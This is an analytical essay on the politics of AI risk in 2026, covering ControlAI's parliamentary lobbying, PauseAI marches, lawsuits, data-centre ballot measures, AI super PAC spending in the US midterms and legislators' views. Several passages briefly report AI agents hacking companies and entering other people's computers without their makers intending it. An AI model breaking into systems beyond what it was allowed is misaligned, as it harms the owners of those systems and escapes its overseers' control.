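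The attack supports both sides of this argument. It showed that AI can break into a well-known technology company, and a defence official could reasonably want that ability before a rival gets it. But OpenAI did not intend its models to attack anyone, and getting ahead of China does not protect a country from losing control of its own systems.

People who have a draft law or policy ready can use an incident to get it adopted, and they may not be the people who want a safer course. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. After a worse AI incident, security agencies might ask for direct control of the most capable models. They could use that control to slow development, or they could continue it in secret, where fewer outsiders could see what went wrong.

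## Who campaigns on AI risk, and do their methods work?

Campaigners for a safer course have draft laws ready for the next incident, and they have tried many ways to get politicians to adopt them. Private briefings for legislators have produced the clearest results so far, including a bill in the British Parliament, but no binding law. Marches are growing from a very low base. Local groups have stopped some data centre projects, mostly out of concern about electricity and water rather than advanced AI.

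### From open letters to campaigns

Experts spoke out before there was much of a movement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company in July.

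In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no policy proposals, which made it easy to sign. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments were already worried about the new chatbots, so the statement may have done little to bring about the summit. But it is still used as a reference, including in the opening of the text that British legislators sign to support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*.

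The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, made a much stricter demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had taken up bills to ban superintelligence.

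The 2023 letter was addressed first to the companies, which could have paused by themselves. Once campaigners sought a ban, they needed support from legislators and voters more than from eminent scientists, because only governments can impose one.

### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI contacts legislators it has never met, briefs those who agree to a meeting about the risk of extinction, and asks them to sign its statement. It later asks signatories to speak publicly or to act in Parliament. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about three staff members recruited 125 British parliamentarians in the sixteen months to May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Almost half of the politicians ControlAI met who were not already supporters signed after the meeting. Mass emails worked far less well. ControlAI's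 British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which won an estimated five to ten signatories.

The success rate for meetings probably overstates how persuasive the briefings are, since politicians who accept a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who decline. Recruitment has also slowed a little. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* put the total above 100 about a year into the campaign, or about eight a month, and the rate from then until May was about five a month.

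After comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, lgonza concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient in recent history. (The post discloses that its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.) But the total for ControlAI includes peers and devolved legislators. Counting only members of the House of Commons, and dividing by the length of each campaign, gives a less flattering picture:

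| Campaign | MPs recruited | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask (for a climate law) | 412 | 9.8 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge (for a referendum on the EU) | 87 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 2.9 | About 3 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour did on average over more than five years, even though Zero Hour had fewer paid lobbyists and its average includes the later period, when the easiest recruits had already signed. Matching Zero Hour's pace is still impressive, because Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, while only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began.

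A signature also commits an MP to fairly little, because the statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised. ControlAI then went further and drafted a bill to ban superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government refused. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that bills without government support seldom become law and often serve to raise awareness.

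British governments usually control what Parliament passes, so campaigners have to persuade ministers as well as backbenchers, and ministers are harder to persuade. AI companies and their allies concentrate on ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings with the industry about AI and roughly one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count.

ControlAI's supporters have at least put AI risk before Parliament. They secured two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. One of them, Ben Lake, was due to lead the first Commons debate on the subject in November, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). The government may still be persuadable, too. In October it was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go, according to *UK wants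 to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

### Marches and walkouts

PauseAI's first protest in Britain, in 2023, consisted of two men outside Google DeepMind's London office, one of them told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The march in February 2026 drew about 300 people. On 21 November 2026 PauseAI marched again, from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the crowd at around 1,000, about three times the February turnout, but Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports only "hundreds".

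Events did more than earlier marches to bring people in. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign in a few days in September, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), Social Change Lab had argued that trigger events mostly strengthen movements that already exist, and that AI had not yet had a trigger event. The September surge fits that argument, because PauseAI had spent three years building a campaign that alarmed people could join. But signing up is easier than marching. Even if only 20,000 people signed up and every marcher in November was one of them, 95% of those who signed up did not march, though many of them may live a long way from London.

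American protests are smaller relative to the population. On 20 October 2026, activists in 50 cities and college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions had founded Irreplaceable, the group behind the walkout, in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports about two dozen people outside OpenAI's offices, and News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of students at one New York campus. If those two protests were typical, between one thousand and a few thousand people took part nationally.

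Nobody has shown that any of these marches changed a policy. Protests by employees have a better record. Social Change Lab credits Google's workers with making the company leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Both groups could withhold work their employers needed, which marchers outside OpenAI cannot do.

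### Hunger strikes, lawsuits and books

Some activists decided that marches were too easy to ignore and went on hunger strike instead. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes hunger strikes in 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. Hunger strikers usually target governments, but these targeted AI companies. Michaël Trazzi, who went without food for a week outside Google DeepMind, argued that activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". The strikes attracted press coverage, but no company stopped work. One lasting result may be Trazzi's continued activism, which included organising a protest in San Francisco in March 2026.

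PauseAI does not let its members break the law, but members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

Some groups campaign through the courts, which takes far fewer people than a march. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November. The plaintiffs want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

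If the plaintiffs won, the court's order would bind the companies without a vote in any legislature. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the main complaint is about a future catastrophe. The suit filed against OpenAI in September, over AI agents entering other people's computers, is narrower and concerns something that has already happened. A suit that eventually fails can still force companies to hand over internal documents if the judge does not dismiss it early.

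Books have reached a few influential people, with mixed results. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published the previous autumn. Seven months later he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. He was already a critic of the AI companies, so the meeting may have affected his demands more than his views. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI, was part of the reason OpenAI was founded. A documentary, *The AI Doc*, reached American cinemas in March 2026, but there seems to be no survey comparing its audience's opinions before and after seeing it.

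### Do data-centre campaigns help?

Residents who oppose data centres have won more concrete victories than any group that campaigns on extinction. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 US states by March 2025. It estimated that local opposition had by then blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, at least 16 projects in all. For the following three months, it put the total blocked or delayed at $98 billion. Residents clearly do stop some projects, but these sums probably exaggerate their effect, because a brief delay to a huge project counts as much as a long one, and developers also have other reasons to drop a project.

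The groups object mainly to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, the loss of farmland and tax breaks for developers. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action helps to explain why they organise so well. The harms fall on a small number of neighbours, who can easily find each other. A county board with a handful of members often makes the decision, and fifty angry residents at a meeting can be enough to sway it.

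This energy may be spreading to AI in general. Protesters outside OpenAI in October carried signs about water and unelected technology companies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists Food & Water Watch and the nurses' union as partners, along with Stop the AI Race, whose main concern is advanced AI. Sanders also linked the two issues in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI.

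The polling suggests that most opponents of data centres have not made the same connection. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to nearby data centres rose while views on regulating AI barely moved. If concern about data centres easily led to demand for AI rules, support for regulation should have risen too, although it was already high and had less room to grow. Blocked projects could still slow AI development by making computing power scarce, but only if developers cannot build elsewhere.

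### What disruptive protest does to opinion

Campaigners thinking of blocking roads or offices need to consider the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates. Most of the relevant evidence comes from climate protest.

In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Social Change Lab surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was small, and a UN climate summit was taking place at the same time, so the protests may not explain all of it. Social Change Lab describes a similar effect from Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads in 2021. Insulate Britain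 was unpopular and declared that it had failed, but Transformer reports that it drew much more attention to home insulation, and that moderate groups then won policy changes.

A randomised trial gives a more mixed picture. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, tested 100 randomly chosen British news articles about disruptive environmental protests. Preliminary results compare 2,573 people who had just read one of them with 649 who had read nothing:

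| | Read nothing | Effect of reading an article |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13 points |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 points |
| Saw themselves as an environmentalist | 54% | −5 points |
| Concern about climate change | – | No measurable effect |
| Intention to act | – | No measurable effect |

The large rise in salience is the least surprising result, since people will mention the environment just after reading about it. The comparison group read nothing, so the trial also cannot separate the effect of disruption from that of reading any article about the environment. Vandeweerdt thinks the gain in policy support probably matters more than the loss of environmentalist identity. For a movement that already has majority support, as AI regulation does, the loss may matter more, because the movement needs more people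 who are willing to act and disruption did not produce them.

In experiments published in 2022 by the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, participants read about movements with a moderate group and a more radical one. When the radicals used extreme tactics, the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison and gained support. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI, politely asking for a permanent ban on superintelligence will not make mandatory standards look moderate.

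### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack.

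No published poll measured support for AI safety groups before and after the attack, so its effect on their reputation is uncertain. It did not stop them from growing. ControlAI had 125 signatories less than a month later, and PauseAI's British branch had its surge of recruits in September. Both are based far from San Francisco, however, and American groups may have suffered more. Many people on social media cheered the attack, but they are not a representative sample of the public.

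Research on other movements is divided. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab warns in Transformer that violence can discredit an entire movement. The political scientist Omar Wasow's study of the 1960s supports this. It estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. The 2022 experiments, some of which described property destruction and violence, found that moderates gained support. But participants read clear descriptions of two separate groups, and a newspaper reader who learns that a suspect used PauseAI's server may not make that distinction.

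The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, because clips had surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

Transformer suggests that the attack on Altman's home may have resulted from warning people about extinction before building a movement that could turn their anger into politics. It argues that climate campaigners warned of catastrophe for decades without comparable violence because people had other ways to act. This explanation is plausible in general but fits the suspect poorly, since he had found a peaceful campaign group two years earlier.

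### What do advocates disagree about?

The oldest dispute is between insiders, who work through government posts, think tanks and the AI companies themselves, and outsiders, who want public pressure. Transformer credits insiders with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But President Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Outsiders conclude that gains nobody votes on are easy to reverse. Insiders such as Anton Leicht reply that expert credibility is the field's main asset, and a badly run popular campaign could waste it.

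The British comparisons suggest that lobbying and public campaigning work best together. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, combined lobbying with about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months later, and it became law in 2008. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, so the campaign didn't have to convince them first, as ControlAI does with AI risk. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers to cite the campaign against the slave trade, which also combined parliamentary work with popular support. That campaign took twenty years to get its first major law, which is probably too long for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

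Advocates also disagree about how many causes to include. Rogers thinks the climate movement could contain very different groups because they all wanted to limit warming, and she doubts whether people worried about copyright, jobs and extinction share a comparable goal. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they accept the group's solutions. Irreplaceable's "freeze" similarly attaches one demand to many grievances. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for a London march on 5 December, instead lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and asks for democratic oversight and regulation in general, so a marcher could agree with all of it without having a view on superintelligence.

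Irreplaceable's coalition covers many causes but is politically narrow. Its partners include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and a campaign against immigration enforcement in schools, a list that will attract few Republicans. De Simone says the movement must avoid the polarisation that climate change suffered in the United States "at all costs". The Statement on Superintelligence drew support from both sides, with Bannon signing alongside prominent Democrats, but signing a statement takes much less commitment than working together.

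The deepest disagreement is over whether to stop developing more powerful AI or help the most careful developer stay ahead. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly to take the second approach. They argued that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for people who take the danger seriously to be in the lead, where they can study the most capable models and influence rules and industry norms.

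Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer gets there first and 20% if a rival does. If the careful developer has a 40% chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16%. If help raises that chance to 60%, the overall risk falls to 14%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total returns to 16% and the help has not reduced the risk.

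De Simone thinks the race is the danger and objects to dividing the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys". Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared the situation to one in which people worried about climate change had founded all three of the biggest oil companies. When Coxon left Anthropic, he complained that it cared more about beating rivals than about safety, which challenges the assumption that a careful developer would stay careful. Supporters of backing a careful developer can answer that a pause binds only those who agree to it, and that if campaigners fail to win one, it will still matter a great deal who leads.

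## What did the 2026 US elections show?

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large electoral test of AI as an issue. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president both put money into them, on opposite sides of the argument over regulation. Voters voted against data centres in almost every local ballot on them. The congressional results are much weaker evidence of voters' views on AI, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats generally.

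### Who spent money, and what did they want?

Most of the money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes four main groups:

| Group | Who is behind it | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation, and one federal law that pre-empts state laws |
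| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced AI, with support from both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, unions of teachers and professors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | The same, and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry |

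Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a related nonprofit (WYSU, 2026), and $40 million in all by Gage's count. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, though such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigning. The researcher Molly White told WYSU that the fight between Leading the Future and Public First mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

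Published totals for all this spending differ because they count different things:

| Count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, 6 November | $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by a chosen list of groups |
| White's tracker, 3 November | $79 million | The same kind of spending, in 68 House and Senate seats |
| Press counts | About $110 million | Probably state elections and other costs as well |

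The first two totals come from federal filings. Transformer's staff choose which groups to follow (*About This Tracker*). *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gave a higher total three days earlier, so late spending cannot explain the gap. White probably counted more groups. Neither total covers state elections, where AI super PACs were also active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). State races, staff, consultants and advertising that does not name a candidate could account for much of the remaining $30 million or so.

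The amount a political group raises is a poor guide to how much it spends on candidates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates announced they had raised more than $140 million by April, about five times the $27.9 million that the whole pro-industry side spent for or against federal candidates. Some of the rest is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

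The groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million, or 61% of Transformer's total. Mancur Olson's theory would predict the opposite. But much of this money came from people who work in the AI industry, so it does not show that the general public has organised.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. Bores ran for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district and lost to Micah Lasher in June.

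Bores lost even though more of this money was spent for him than against him, so the result does not show that the industry bought a critic's defeat. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (These add up to slightly more than Sledge's figure, perhaps because one count includes allied groups.) Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of it.

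Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. It may also have shown other legislators that they could face similar spending against them if they sponsor an AI law, even if the advertisements changed few votes in New York.

### Who won in November?

Public First reportedly won 10 of its 17 congressional races. All six candidates that Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five that Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Gage adds these up to "11 for 11", but that counts the Ohio Republican Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage says it picked, though it won in safe seats.

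The results look different when sorted by party. This table covers the races Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats and one Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed:

| Group | Helped a Democrat or opposed a Republican | Helped a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won 1 of 1 | Won 0 of 3 |
| Public First | Won 4 of 4 | Won 1 of 5 |
| Tomorrow Together | Won 6 of 6 | – |
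| Guardrails Alliance | Won 4 of 4 | – |

The candidate won every time a group backed a Democrat, but only one of the eight times a group backed a Republican, whatever the group's position on AI. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The candidates' parties were a better predictor of these results than their backers were.

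Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Other wealthy donors also did badly. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that several prominent candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry lost. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, adds that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races. All of this could have happened even if voters had no opinion about AI.

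### What would 10 wins out of 17 prove?

A group's record means little until we know how many races its candidates would have won without its help. If candidate *i* had a chance pᵢ of winning anyway, the expected number of wins is the sum of those chances, and the group's apparent effect is:

Effect = actual wins − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₇)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group backs four candidates in safe seats, who each have a 95% chance, and 13 in close races. The safe seats contribute 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 expected wins. In a good year for Democrats, a Democrat in a close race might have an 80% chance and a Republican 20%. The meaning of 10 wins then depends on which party the group backed:

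| Candidates in the 13 close races | Expected wins | 10 wins is |
|---|---|---|
| All Democrats | 3.8 + 10.4 = 14.2 | 4.2 fewer than expected |
| Seven Democrats, six Republicans | 3.8 + 5.6 + 1.2 = 10.6 | 0.6 fewer |
| All Republicans | 3.8 + 2.6 = 6.4 | 3.6 more |

So the same record could be dismal or impressive. Luck would also often change the total by one or two wins. The middle row is closest to Public First's situation because the group backed candidates from both parties. In that row, 10 wins is roughly what would have happened anyway.

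A perfect record can also be misleading. If each of Tomorrow Together's six targets had an 80% chance of losing, all six would lose about 26% of the time (0.8⁶) even if the group had done nothing. The true chance would be higher, because a national swing moves many races in the same direction.

Groups can also improve their win rate by choosing easy races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, a win rate of 91% overall and 56% in competitive races. White argues that the money spent on safe seats buys or rewards loyalty, in which case the win rate is the wrong measure of Fairshake's success.

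AI groups spent very little where it could have changed control of Congress. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White found that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money went to competitive races, but this is consistent with Sledge's finding because it includes crypto money and close primaries. Leading the Future did spend heavily on one race, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. Stan puts this spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money, some of it for her primary runoff.

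Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes advertisements accusing Graham of caring more about President Trump's data centre than about the cost of living. AI is more likely to have mattered in this race than in any other, but the advertisements also attacked Graham over living costs and loyalty to Trump, and both issues were hurting Republicans elsewhere.

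Newsweek also reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records favouring rapid AI adoption. To tell whether those records hurt them, we would need to know how common such records were among Republicans who kept their seats. If they were just as common, the 13 losses would not be evidence that voters punished support for AI.

Even a group that clearly swung a race might not have changed anyone's mind about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, using generic names and advertisements that did not mention AI. Voters who responded to these advertisements might have been voting on other issues.

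### Forty of 41 votes against data centres

The local ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters want, because they were directly about data centres. Voters in ten states decided 41 of them, almost half in Ohio. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The only measure that went the other way was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also applied to other developments.

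The side opposing data centres won both when that meant voting yes and when it meant voting no. So the results can't be explained by the fact that some voters reject any measure they don't understand, or that others tend to vote yes.

The 98% success rate in these 41 places does not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project is planned or residents have already organised. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities, nationally and in every closely fought Senate state, opposed having a data centre built in their community. Most Republicans opposed it too, even as they voted for Republican candidates. In Mills, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily likewise sees little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local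 votes.

Local measures let people vote on an issue that might never decide which candidate they choose, so a Republican who disliked data centres could vote against one without abandoning the party.

### What did the exit polls measure?

Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats this as evidence that the issue mattered a great deal, but also reports an NBC poll from October in which it barely registered. AI also came last in a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, whose founder described the results in a *Newsweek* webinar that Mills covered:

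| Poll | What people were asked | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | How much of a factor it was in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |

As in the pre-election polls on salience, the 56% figure depends on whether respondents have to choose between issues, so it does not mean that over half of voters chose a candidate because of AI. Economic issues ranked higher in the same exit polls, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026), and CBS News also says data centres were not the most important issue.

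The question behind the 56% may have been about AI data centres rather than AI in general. Gage describes it as covering "AI and data centers", but Reason and CBS News both say it was about AI data centres. If they are right, someone worried about superintelligence but indifferent to data centres could have answered that the issue was not a factor.

Reason says voters' main worry about data centres is that they will raise electricity prices. It argues that the 3% understates the issue, because some of the many voters who named the cost of living were angry partly about data centres. That seems plausible, but it also means that much of the apparent concern about AI is concern about household bills. People in Cygnal's focus groups also called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. None of these concerns is about people losing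 control of AI systems.

Voters could give AI low priority and still be unhappy with the industry. When Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents named AI companies and data centres along with health insurers and drug companies. But a crackdown could mean higher electricity charges for data centres or safety tests for new models.

Talking about data centres did not clearly help the candidates who did it most. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more willing to campaign on the issue.

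As a party, Democrats did gain an advantage on the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart Research exit poll, released by the advocacy group Climate Power, in which they led by 21 points on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. In AP-NORC's September poll, they had led Republicans by only two points on AI itself. Some of the difference must come from the different samples and the general swing to Democrats, but we would also expect a gap if many voters see data centres and AI as separate issues.

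## How do political leaders come to support or resist limits on AI?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so from January a party whose leaders say they want limits on AI will decide which bills come to a vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, says his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, most bills would need at least 4 Republican senators to pass and 11 to override a veto.

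Some Republicans in Congress already worry about AI, while others think the danger is invented. Most Republican voters want more regulation, so public opinion alone cannot explain why their representatives disagree.

### What politicians themselves believe

The most detailed survey of American politicians is now several years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws on responses from about 500 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022, and about 500 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

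| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points |

Republican support rose by 25 points in a year, too large a change to be due to chance even in a sample this small. Officials of both parties expected broadly similar harms from AI and disagreed mainly about what to do. But 52% said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI, which probably made many of these opinions easy to change.

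Teneo's 2026 poll asked British MPs which arguments against AI would persuade their colleagues, so the answers are guesses about other MPs. Fraud and abuse was the most popular choice, picked by 31%, just ahead of unpredictable harm. A fifth of the 72 Labour MPs chose job losses, compared with about one of the 21 Conservatives.

Teneo also asked what would reassure MPs who were worried about AI. A third chose the claim that AI will assist more jobs than it replaces, and only 14% chose stricter rules for the riskiest systems. 64% thought the most persuasive benefit to society would be faster diagnosis and new treatments in the National Health Service. An MP could take the dangers seriously and still hesitate over a law that might delay those treatments.

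Members of Congress rarely answer surveys, and there seems to be no recent poll of them or of members of the European Parliament on these questions. Reporters' interviews are a poor substitute. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW they took AI's risks seriously, days after Trump had called those risks a hoax. The following week, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a way to make money but also distrusted the largest AI companies. Congress has about 270 Republicans, so neither article shows which view is more common.

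### What changes a politician's mind?

September 2026 is a rough test of what moves legislators, because expert warnings increased suddenly while public opinion had barely changed since the spring. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that several cross-party efforts began or revived within a week of current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees speaking publicly about existential risk. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. Democrat Ted Lieu promoted a bill he wrote with Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could use.

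Insiders' warnings seem to have persuaded some legislators faster than constituents had, though the attack on Hugging Face in July had already made those legislators more receptive. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do.

Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate who lost the Senate race in Michigan, shows how hard it is to separate these influences. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Rogers, a Trump ally, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development". He may have meant it, but he was also running in a swing state where slowing AI was probably popular. According to Gage, a group that favours rapid AI development spent about $1 million supporting him, so he kept some of the industry's support despite his statement.

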